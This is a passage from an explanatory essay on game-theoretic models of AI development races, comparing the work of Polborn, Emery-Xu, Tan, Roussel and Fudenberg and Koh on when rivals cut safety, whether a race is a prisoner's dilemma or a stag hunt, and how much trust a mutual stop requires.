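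Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 86% of the time. At lower levels, luck matters more and public information is safer. They conclude that states should be more open early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy may be safer near the end.

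They illustrate the relaxing effect with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles by the time they learned, in 1961, that the Soviets had 4. The 1957 launch of Sputnik had the other effect, spurring the Americans on by revealing a close race.

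These stories fit the model only loosely. They show governments hurrying, but the paper doesn't measure how much safety anyone gave up. Good news about a rival reduces the danger only if the people who receive it act on it. Players in the model do so at once, but General Groves didn't slow the Manhattan Project when the British told him that Germany was making no progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state then lowers its own safety when it faces a less careful one. They suggest that autocracies would be the less careful states, partly from research into how governments treat military casualties. That research is weak evidence of how governments would treat a disaster that also killed their own leaders.

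### How one player sets the risk for everyone

In Polborn's model of dangerous technologies, how much the careful players fear a disaster does not affect the outcome. Each player chooses a number *x*, and a higher *x* means fewer restrictions on its technology. Above some unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone, so the risk depends only on the highest *x* that any player chooses.

If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions make a player stronger. A player's chance of winning is its own *x*<sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of everyone's *x*<sup>α</sup>. A higher α, the contest's sensitivity, gives the stronger player a bigger advantage. Each player gets −1 from a catastrophe, 0 from losing and π from winning, and π can differ between players.

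In equilibrium, all the players choose the same *x*. Any player stricter than the loosest one will loosen its restrictions to that player's level, because doing so improves its chance of winning without adding any risk.

Once all the players are level, a player adds risk only by going further than the rest. The player with the highest π has the most to gain from that, so if this player would rather not go further, neither would anyone else. The other players' valuations therefore don't affect the level at which the group settles.

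For *N* players at a common level *x*, Polborn's condition for an equilibrium is

[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × α × π/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ ε(*x*),

where π is the highest valuation in the group. The left side reflects what that player would gain from loosening its restrictions a little more. On the right, ε(*x*) is the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival falls when *x* rises by 1%. The lowest *x* that satisfies the condition gives the best equilibrium. Dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium too, since a player who tightens up alone gives away the prize and saves nobody. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in expecting players to settle on the best one.

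Suppose there are two players and α is 2. Any *x* up to 0.1 is safe, and above that the chance of survival is exp(−(*x* − 0.1)), which makes ε(*x*) equal to *x*. If π is 0.5 for both players, the left side is ¼ × 2 × 0.5/1.25, or 0.2, so they both choose an *x* of 0.2 and the risk of catastrophe is about 9.5%.

If one player's π rises to 5, the left side becomes ¼ × 2 × 5/3.5, or about 0.71. Both players move to 0.71, and the risk rises to about 46%, even though the other player's values haven't changed.

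The first player's expected payoff falls from 0.13 to −0.32. It would do better to give up the prize for certain in a world without the risk, but it can't choose that. If it went back to 0.1 while its rival stayed at 0.71, it would face the same 46% risk with almost no chance of winning, and its payoff would be −0.45. Here, the assumption that the rival is reckless determines the first player's best choice.

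Neither player is very careful by ordinary standards. A player with a π of 0.5 would accept up to a 33% chance of catastrophe, if it were otherwise certain to win, rather than lose safely. A player with a π of 5 would accept up to 83%. In the first model's terms, these players have enmities of 0.33 and 0.83.

A rival with ordinary values can do as much harm if it underestimates the risk. Polborn assumes that everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose instead that the second player has the same π of 0.5 as the first but believes that the danger grows only 28% as fast as it really does. It will then choose 0.71, just as a rival who wants the prize ten times as badly would, and the first player will follow. Unlike that rival, the sceptical player would return to 0.2 if shown good evidence of the danger, and so would the first player.

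Strong competition can also be dangerous when players only mildly want to win. In one of Polborn's examples, risk rises linearly with *x*, and each of two players values the prize a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is about 7% if α is 3, but about 42% if α is 30, when a slight advantage almost guarantees victory.

### When each developer adds its own risk

The argument for matching a reckless rival assumes that only the least cautious developer affects the risk. Suppose instead that either developer's system can go wrong independently, and that each contributes half the danger. The chance of survival is then exp(−½(*x*₁ − 0.1) − ½(*x*₂ − 0.1)) when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both above the safe level of 0.1.

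With both developers at 0.71, the risk is still 46%. If the careful one drops to 0.1 while the reckless one stays at 0.71, the risk falls to 26%. The careful developer then has almost no chance of winning the prize, but its payoff improves from −0.32 to −0.26, so restraint is now better than matching its rival.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also lets each company add its own hazard. Gan calculates that restraint by one of three AI companies achieves about 27% of what a common rule would.

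Shared responsibility can also reduce safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the enmity model so that the loser's safety counts along with the winner's. Restraint by one state does some good, but each state controls only part of the danger, so it is more tempted to leave restraint to the other. If both states' safety counts equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows anything about capabilities, they choose 55% as much safety as they would if only the winner's counted, provided they would already be cutting corners in that case.

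Polborn's assumption fits the fear of igniting the atmosphere well. If a large bomb would have set fire to the air, it wouldn't have mattered how many smaller ones had gone off safely. Soviet and American germ laboratories were different because each could leak independently, so closing one removed a source of accidents whatever the other side did.

AI probably has some of both. If there is a level of capability at which nobody's control methods work, the most advanced developer determines the risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes this, in a model where companies watch each other over time. But a company can also lose control of its system through a training mistake or poor security that another company may avoid. The more the danger comes from such separate mistakes, the more a careful developer achieves by slowing down alone.

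Polborn's result also depends on both players choosing at the same time. If the careful developer could visibly commit to 0.1 beforehand, its rival would have a weaker opponent to beat and would choose only about 0.24. The risk would then be about 13%, even if it depended only on the least careful player. As in the enmity model, a binding promise helps far more than the same behaviour when a rival doesn't expect it to last.

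Another reason to doubt that everyone would end up at exactly the same level is that players in the model can loosen restrictions without spending anything. Polborn notes that if loosening them took expensive investment, players who cared much less about the prize might stay behind the leaders. The most eager player would still determine the risk, but careful developers would no longer automatically copy that player.

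### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

Polborn finds that two is the worst number of competitors. A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the industry among more companies raises the risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) Polborn worked on both papers, but their assumptions differ.

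In Polborn's first model, players are more cautious when they have more competitors. A player who goes further than everyone else suffers any catastrophe that follows, however many rivals it has. But it gains less from going further as the number of rivals grows, because a small advantage over nine rivals is less likely to win the prize than a small advantage over one. An extra player also adds no danger by itself, because the danger depends only on the player who goes furthest.

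In the second model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies split a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

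In the enmity model, adding teams increases the danger in another way. When teams know nothing about capabilities, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team suffers from the cut only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than skipping precautions. Adding teams then reduces the risk, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

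So the answer depends largely on who bears the consequences of carelessness. In Polborn's first model, a player who raises the risk bears them in full, whereas in the enmity model, a team that cuts safety and loses faces none for having done so. The fixed pool of resources adds further pressure to cut safety, since every company has to give up speed to be safer.

The claim that two is the worst number has a condition attached. Polborn proves it only for cases where the highest π is at most 1, meaning that nobody values the prize more than they fear catastrophe. That leaves out the very reckless player in the example above. With the same α and the same chance of survival, the condition gives these risks:

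| Number of players | Highest π is 0.5 | Highest π is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 46% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 52% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 39% |

When the most eager player is very reckless, three or five players are more dangerous than two. A larger field is also more likely to include such a player. If each player has a 10% chance of having a π of 5 and otherwise has a π of 0.5, the average risk is about 16% with two players, 23% with five and 26% with ten. Polborn's reassuring result about the number of players therefore applies to fairly cautious developers, and anyone who assumes a reckless rival cannot rely on it.

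These differences affect whether mergers are good policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes help, and Armstrong and colleagues also favour mergers. In Polborn's first model, merging two cautious developers into one removes the contest and makes everyone safer, but merging five of them into two more than doubles the risk in the table. A merger would still help there if it removed the most reckless player.

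Restricting resources such as computing power can also backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each can then pursue both speed and precautions. When there are many, extra resources would make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

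The paper also finds value in a cautious public project and in credible commitments to go slowly, since rivals should respond by slowing down too. A reckless-rival assumption predicts the opposite, but rivals also slow down in both of the older models when the careful side can commit first.

If the least careful developer determines the risk, as in Polborn's first model, persuading the careful ones to value safety more doesn't reduce it, so regulators should concentrate on the developer that most wants to win. They could reduce what it stands to gain, or make a small lead less valuable. In the example with a π of 5, halving α to 1 brings both players down to about 0.36 and cuts the risk from 46% to 23%.

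## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

People who think an agreement to stop building AI is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by building, no matter what the other does. Others think it is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would rather stop if the other does too. In both games, a side that is sure its rival will build should build as well. The two camps disagree about whether either side would have a reason to start again once both had stopped.

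### The two games

Suppose two players each choose whether to build or hold back. A player's payoff is *R* if both hold back, *P* if both build, *T* if only that player builds, and *S* if only the other player builds.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Building is better for each player than holding back, whether the other player holds back (*T* > *R*) or builds (*P* > *S*). Both therefore build and get *P*, although both would have preferred *R*. Grace's simple arms race is a prisoner's dilemma.

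In a stag hunt, *R* > *T*, while *R* > *P* and *P* > *S* still hold. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. The game has two equilibria, one in which both developers hold back and one in which both build.

A nuclear standoff can be a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, describes two countries that can each retaliate after an attack, though striking first would weaken the other's retaliation. If neither strikes, each gets 0. If both strike, each gets −4. If only one strikes, it gets −2 and the other gets −5. Neither country wants to start a war, but one that expects an attack would rather strike too.

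### The case that restraint is hopeless

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months could become permanent. In a close race, either side could break out of an agreement, and each would fear that the other was about to. He hoped instead for a large lead for the United States and its allies. They could use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment, but a two-month lead would be too short for that.

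A government is tempted to break out only if it prefers breaking out alone to mutual restraint (*T* > *R*), as in a prisoner's dilemma. The fear that the other side will break out also exists in a stag hunt, but good monitoring can remove it there, because neither side wants to break out once it knows that the other has stopped. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds only if the temptation is real. He infers the temptation from the size of the prize, but breaking out also risks a catastrophe, so whether a government is tempted depends on how the prize compares with the risk.

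### When both sides would stay stopped

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes that comparison with a small model. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. The winner of a race gets *W* if it keeps control of its AI, and the loser then gets −*W*. With probability *q*, the winner loses control, and the catastrophe costs each side *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The four payoffs are:

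- *R* = 0
- *T* = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*
- *P* = −*qD*
- *S* = −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

*W* doesn't appear in *P* because each side is as likely to lose it as to win it.

Once the other side has stopped, building alone is a mistake if *T* is below 0. Rearranging gives

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Above this threshold the race is a stag hunt, and an agreement to stop is stable. Below it, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%, as these payoffs show for a *W* of 1:

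| Outcome for one side | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (*R*) | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone (*T*) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build (*P*) | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It holds back alone (*S*) | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 1% chance of doom. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, wrote that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%", which is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

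*W* and *D* stand for whatever the decision-makers care about. The post's author calls a ratio of nine conservative, since catastrophe means permanently losing control of the future and probably extinction. One reader replied that leaders might value winning far more than this ratio allows, because they personally could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues instead that supporters of racing overestimate its private benefits. Nobody has measured the ratio for any actual leader, so the model shows only that an agreement could hold.

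In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race between states a "trust dilemma". The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, a race endangers the survival it is meant to protect, because it makes war and loss of control more likely.

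*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities may all be hurrying, but that doesn't mean any of them gains by it. This matters for the reckless-rival assumption because people often believe that racing is in rivals' interest and conclude that they will never stop. If that belief is wrong, the rivals' current speed is weak evidence of how they would respond to a workable agreement.

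### Against a rival certain to build

Now suppose that the rival will build whatever happens. The careful developer can only choose between *P* and *S*, and the difference is

*P* − *S* = (1 − *q*)*W*.

This is positive for every *q* below 1, so racing is the best reply even if the chance of catastrophe is 99%. The harm from catastrophe, *D*, cancels out because the rival's decision has already exposed everyone to the danger, and the careful developer can affect only who wins if there is no catastrophe.

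Assuming that the rival is reckless matters here because it removes the equilibrium in which both sides stop. With *q* at 20%, the careful developer must then choose between payoffs of −1.8 and −2.6, whereas an agreement would have been worth 0.

A developer that wrongly trusts its rival to hold back gets −2.6 instead of the −1.8 it would have got by building, a loss of 0.8. A developer that builds when its rival would have held back loses 1, or 1.8 if its building makes the rival build too. Even if that loss is only 1, holding back has the higher expected payoff when the rival is more than about 44% likely to hold back.

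How bad it would be to lose also affects the advantage of racing, although it doesn't affect the threshold for a stable agreement. If the loser gets 0 instead of −*W*, perhaps because the winner shares most of its values, the advantage of racing against a rival that is certain to build falls by half, from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Changing the assumptions

The risk of catastrophe is irrelevant to the careful developer's choice only because the model assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins, that racing doesn't increase it, and that the loser's AI can't do any harm.

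Suppose first that the developers differ, with a risk of *q*<sub>c</sub> if the careful one wins and *q*<sub>r</sub> if its rival does. Racing against a certain builder is then better if

(2 − *q*<sub>c</sub> − *q*<sub>r</sub>)*W* > (*q*<sub>c</sub> − *q*<sub>r</sub>)*D*.

A worse catastrophe strengthens the case for racing if the careful developer is safer than its rival, because the right side is then negative, and strengthens the case for stopping if the careful developer's system is more dangerous. For example, if *D* is nine times *W* and the rival's risk is 10%, the careful developer should stop if its own risk is above 28%.

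An agreement can also fail because a developer thinks it is safer than its rival. A developer that puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 20% will be tempted to break the agreement, because if it builds alone, it faces only the 5% risk. The August post cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both given probabilities of catastrophe of 10% or more, as evidence that leaders should favour an agreement given their own beliefs. But those estimates are for AI in general, and each man may think his own company's risk is lower.

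Racing is also likely to raise the risk, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the risk is *q* when the rival builds unhurried and *q′* when both race, racing is better only if

*q′* − *q* < (1 − *q*)*W*/*D*.

With *q* at 20% and *D* at nine times *W*, the careful developer should hold back if a race would push the risk above about 29%. If *D* is 99 times *W*, it should hold back even if a race would raise the risk by just one percentage point. So a developer that fears catastrophe enough may do best to stop even when its rival won't. *Pause from Behind* reaches a similar conclusion for a developer that is losing the race, provided that stopping reduces the risk of an AI takeover.

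Finally, the model assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. If it can't, a second project adds another chance of catastrophe. Suppose the loser's AI also goes wrong with probability *q*, independently of the winner's, and can still destroy everyone. If *q* is 20%, the total risk when both build is 36%. Racing is then worth −3.24, which is worse than the −2.6 from holding back alone.

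In this version, if the rival is certain to build, holding back is the best response whenever *q* is above *W*/*D*, or about 11% in the example. Holding back is then the best choice whatever the rival does, making this what game theorists call a Harmony game. The post's author accepts in a comment that this could happen over a wide range of risks if the AI of a developer that loses the race can be dangerous.

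### A rival that thinks the risk is small

A rival that cares about catastrophe can still ruin an agreement if it thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose the careful developer believes that *q* is 20%, but its rival believes it is 5%. The rival then values building alone at 0.5, so it will break any agreement it can break without being punished. In the simple model, the careful developer should then race, as it should against a rival that is indifferent to catastrophe.

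But the careful developer may gain more by convincing its rival of the risk than by racing. Racing improves its payoff from −2.6 to −1.8, while convincing the rival that the risk is above 10% would make possible an agreement worth 0. The rival has reason to distrust a competitor's warnings, so it would need evidence it could check for itself.

The same evidence would have less effect on an indifferent rival. If the rival considers catastrophe exactly as bad as losing, its *D* equals its *W*, and it is tempted to cheat on an agreement as long as it puts the risk below 50%. Chinese leaders' beliefs about the risk are therefore as important as how much they want to win.

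### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the results depend on four variables:

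- The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The *winner's advantage*, from 0 to 1, is how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* can be greater than the value of winning.
- *Technological uncertainty* is meant to represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, it measures how much luck affects who wins.

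For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds for the cost of catastrophe:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the game is a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Below the lower threshold, racing is the only equilibrium. Above the upper threshold, both states pause even without trusting each other. In the top row, a state should pause when the level of harm reaches 1.6 times the value of a safe win, or 8.9 times if it assumes its rival is reckless.

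A state with a big enough lead may not need to know what kind of rival it has. Suppose uncertainty is 0.1, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced. If the leader pauses while the other state races, it still wins 62% of the time, and its AI is then safe. The leader should pause if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, while the other state will keep racing until that harm reaches about 3.6. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety, though the leader here pauses for its own benefit and doesn't need its rival to be permanently far behind.

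These results depend on the assumption that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and that if both pause, one of them eventually wins safely. This unusual kind of pause is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, racing would again be the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, however bad a catastrophe would be.

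Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and government action, including President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and governments don't always share the public's worries. Roussel and colleagues themselves say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

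### The suicide region

Shared danger has no such calming effect in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025. Two sides are deciding whether to deploy an AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AGI works, which has probability π. If it fails, both sides lose *D*. When the runner-up gets nothing, their expected payoffs are:

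- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. The side prefers to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

If π is 80%, *I* is 1, *D* is 50 and *V* is 5, the leader expects −7 and the follower −10. Each side therefore rushes to deploy an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off than having no AGI at all. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the *suicide region*, which runs from 1.25 to 13.75 in this example.

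If *D* doubles to 100, the top of the region rises to 26.25. Tan correctly concludes that a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region, but this is less alarming than it sounds. The bottom of the region stays at 1.25, so a larger *D* makes more of the deployments that would have happened anyway bad bets, but it doesn't make anyone deploy for a smaller prize.

A larger catastrophe does speed up the race if each side believes its own AI is safer. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference between the two sides' chances of success. If a side puts its own chance at 85% and its rival's at 80%, the premium in the example is 2.5. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so this side would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

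Tan therefore expects little from voluntary pauses, or from a smaller AI disaster that serves as a warning. One proposed remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the leader wait as long as society would want, and Tan admits that nobody could afford that. Another remedy is to share the prize, much as in the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied. In the example, the runner-up would need about 48% of the prize.

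### Why the two papers disagree

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0. In the example, if its rival waits, a side would get −7 by deploying and 0 by waiting, so it would wait. The same is true throughout the suicide region, because Tan defines it as the range in which the leader expects to lose by deploying.

So the suicide region is a stag hunt, but its analysis rules out the equilibrium in which both developers stop. It therefore predicts a race to ruin, whereas the August post finds a workable agreement. If deployment costs nothing, the suicide region begins at the same level of risk as the August post's stag hunt, because deploying alone is worth less than 0 when the chance of failure is above *V*/(*V* + *D*).

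Tan draws a similar contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND. In the report's model, each of two countries either accelerates or keeps to a baseline pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. If either accelerates, both face a shared loss. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Before the shared loss, that country gains 0.3 × (10 − 4), or 1.8, on average. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 1.8 and a stag hunt if it is higher.

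Tan says this model describes countries before a race begins, while in Tan's own model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default". Like Tan, Abraham and colleagues find that a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to. The papers differ on whether the rival can still stop. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they consider a rival that might pause as well as one that races.

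The models therefore predict different outcomes after a warning disaster. In a stag hunt, a disaster that convinces both sides that *q* is above the threshold makes an agreement stable. In Tan's model, such a disaster speeds up the race if each side thinks itself safer, and otherwise changes nothing unless it leads governments to alter the payoffs.

Tan's assumption is most plausible near the end of a race, when a rival may be about to deploy and there is little time to check. Even in Tan's account, a leader that can verify its rival is far from deployment goes back to weighing the full harm of a catastrophe. But if a lagging side learns that its rival is almost ready, it may rush out an unsafe system.

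Rivals that can watch each other may still end up in either equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper focuses on is a race. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high levels, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

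In one intermediate case, evenly matched firms are worth 0.40 each if they both keep to a safe pace and about 0.345 if they race. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. So racing is the best reply to a reckless rival, but only by about 1.5%, and a firm that wrongly assumes its rival is reckless could lose nearly ten times as much. When the hazard is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, because a firm that is behind adds no danger until it catches up.

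## A model of a rival who may never stop

A developer rarely knows whether its rival could still stop, so it has to act on a guess. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how confident it has to be in that guess. They begin with two firms that see each other's every move and know each other to be rational, meaning only that each maximizes its own expected profit. They then add a delay in noticing what the rival has done, followed by the possibility that the rival will never stop. Asked at Davos about slowing down together, Dario Amodei said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The firms in the model can't sign agreements, so it shows how far firms might coordinate without them.

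### Where two rational firms stop

Two firms start with equal technology and advance at the same speed until they stop. Stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

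A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares the percentage by which another step would raise all its future profits with the chance that the step would wipe them out. If another month of work would add 5% to profits but bring a 6% chance of disaster, the firm should stop.

The stopping point in the model is the first level of technology *t* at which, with the two firms level, one more step isn't worth the danger even if the rival stays where it is. In symbols,

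∂ log π/∂*t*<sub>own</sub> ≤ λ(*t*),

where π is the firm's profit and λ(*t*) is the hazard at that level. The left side is the proportional gain from one more step.

Suppose both firms have reached this point and one of them stops. The other sees this immediately and stops too, because going on alone is no longer worth the danger. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the race. If it went on instead, its rival might advance as well, which would make going on even less attractive. So neither firm passes the stopping point in any equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

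Even so, firms that care only about profit will run large risks before they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's technology gains value at a rate of 30% a year, and customers drift towards whichever firm is ahead. When two firms are level, each gains 80% a year from advancing, and 50 points of that come from the chance to take the other's customers. The hazard rate for a disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. Both firms stop after about 3.5 years, by which time the chance of a disaster has reached 78%. A firm whose only competitor never got started would stop after 1.9 years, when the chance has reached 44%.

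Before the stopping point, the firms are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and an announcement that one had stopped would not make the other stop. After it, they are in a stag hunt, where each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. The firm that stops first now loses customers to its rival while its own technology stands still, and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop.

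Fudenberg and Koh study this in a simpler setting in which the race has already reached the stopping point. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a constant rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β, and the hazard λ is constant and greater than α. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if

ω ≤ *r*α/(λ − α + β).

In the paper's worked example, *r* is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. If time is measured in years, a race carries a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. The threshold for ω is 1/15, which means the rival takes 15 years on average to notice a stop. The chance that it notices before disaster strikes is then only 1 in 16, which is just enough to make stopping first worthwhile. With these numbers, firms that know each other to be rational can therefore manage with very poor monitoring. Even when monitoring is worse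 than that, both firms stopping together remains an equilibrium, as does the endless race.

Real delays can be very long. Alibek did not believe until 1991 that Nixon had really given up germ weapons.

With faster detection, rational firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop gains a lead during the detection delay. So they may hold out past the stopping point. If the delay is short, holding out for long makes no sense, because the lead is small and the danger is as great as ever. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the expected overshoot that shrinks to zero as detection becomes immediate. But the limit is loose. In the example, it applies only when the average delay is under about 20 days, and when that delay is one week, it allows an overshoot of about five months.

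### Adding a firm that never stops

In the model so far, each firm knows that its rival would stop if it saw good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh now assume that each firm is rational with probability *p* and is otherwise a "crazy type" that never stops. A firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

The idea comes from Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), which tries to explain why a big company might start ruinous price wars to scare off small competitors. In the model, a monopolist faces possible entrants to its market one after another. Fighting an entrant costs the monopolist more than giving way. It has no reason to fight the last one, since there is nobody left to scare off. The second-to-last entrant can work this out, so it has nothing to fear either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier entrant, so if everyone knows the monopolist's motives, they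 all enter.

This changes if the entrants have even a little doubt about whether the monopolist enjoys fighting. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it does, and each would lose as much from a fight as it would gain if the monopolist gave way. Out of 100 entrants, the first 97 stay away. Even an ordinary monopolist would certainly fight any of the first 96, so that later entrants would still think it might enjoy fighting, and it would probably fight the 97th. In a second version of the model, the entrant may also be tough, and the two can end up in something like a price war in which both expect to lose money.

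In an AI race, by contrast, a rational firm gains nothing from looking crazy once its rival has decided to race forever. The firm keeps racing because it suspects that stopping would achieve nothing.

### Three zones of trust

In this model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh compare five scenarios to find out how much trust the firms need. The values below are for the example above with ω at 0.5, an average delay of two years, and are measured in years' worth of the firm's current profit.

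| Course of events | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | *V*<sub>race</sub> = 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | *V*<sub>alone</sub> = 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| The firm stops first and a rational rival follows on noticing | *V*<sub>first</sub> = *V*<sub>alone</sub> + ω(1/*r* − *V*<sub>alone</sub>)/(ω + *r* + λ + β) | 3.24 |
| A rational rival stops now and the firm races on until it has confirmation | *V*<sub>wait</sub> = (*r* + ω)/[*r*(ω + *r* + λ − α)] | 5.45 |
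| Both firms stop now | *V*<sub>both</sub> = 1/*r* | 10 |

If the rival never stops, a firm always does better by racing than by stopping (1.18 versus 0.74 in this example), because the disaster comes either way and the firm earns more before then if it races. If the rival is rational, a firm that stops first gets nearly three times as much as it would from an endless race.

Two thresholds follow. The first is for stopping together, when each firm expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment. The temptation is to race on until there is proof that the rival really has stopped. Stopping at once is better if the odds that the rival is rational, *p*/(1 − *p*), are at least

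(*V*<sub>race</sub> − *V*<sub>alone</sub>)/(*V*<sub>both</sub> − *V*<sub>wait</sub>).

The other threshold is for stopping first, when a firm expects its rival to race until it notices. That is worthwhile if the odds are at least

(*V*<sub>race</sub> − *V*<sub>alone</sub>)/(*V*<sub>first</sub> − *V*<sub>race</sub>).

If detection is too slow for *V*<sub>first</sub> to exceed *V*<sub>race</sub>, no amount of trust makes stopping first worthwhile. The numerator in both cases is the loss from stopping when the rival never will. When ω is below β, the formula for stopping together holds with β in place of ω.

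In the example, the odds of 0.096 and 0.211 correspond to probabilities of 8.7% and 17.4%. The next table gives a firm's expected payoff from each option at three levels of trust. The first two payoff columns assume that a rational rival stops now, and the last two assume that it races until it notices a stop.

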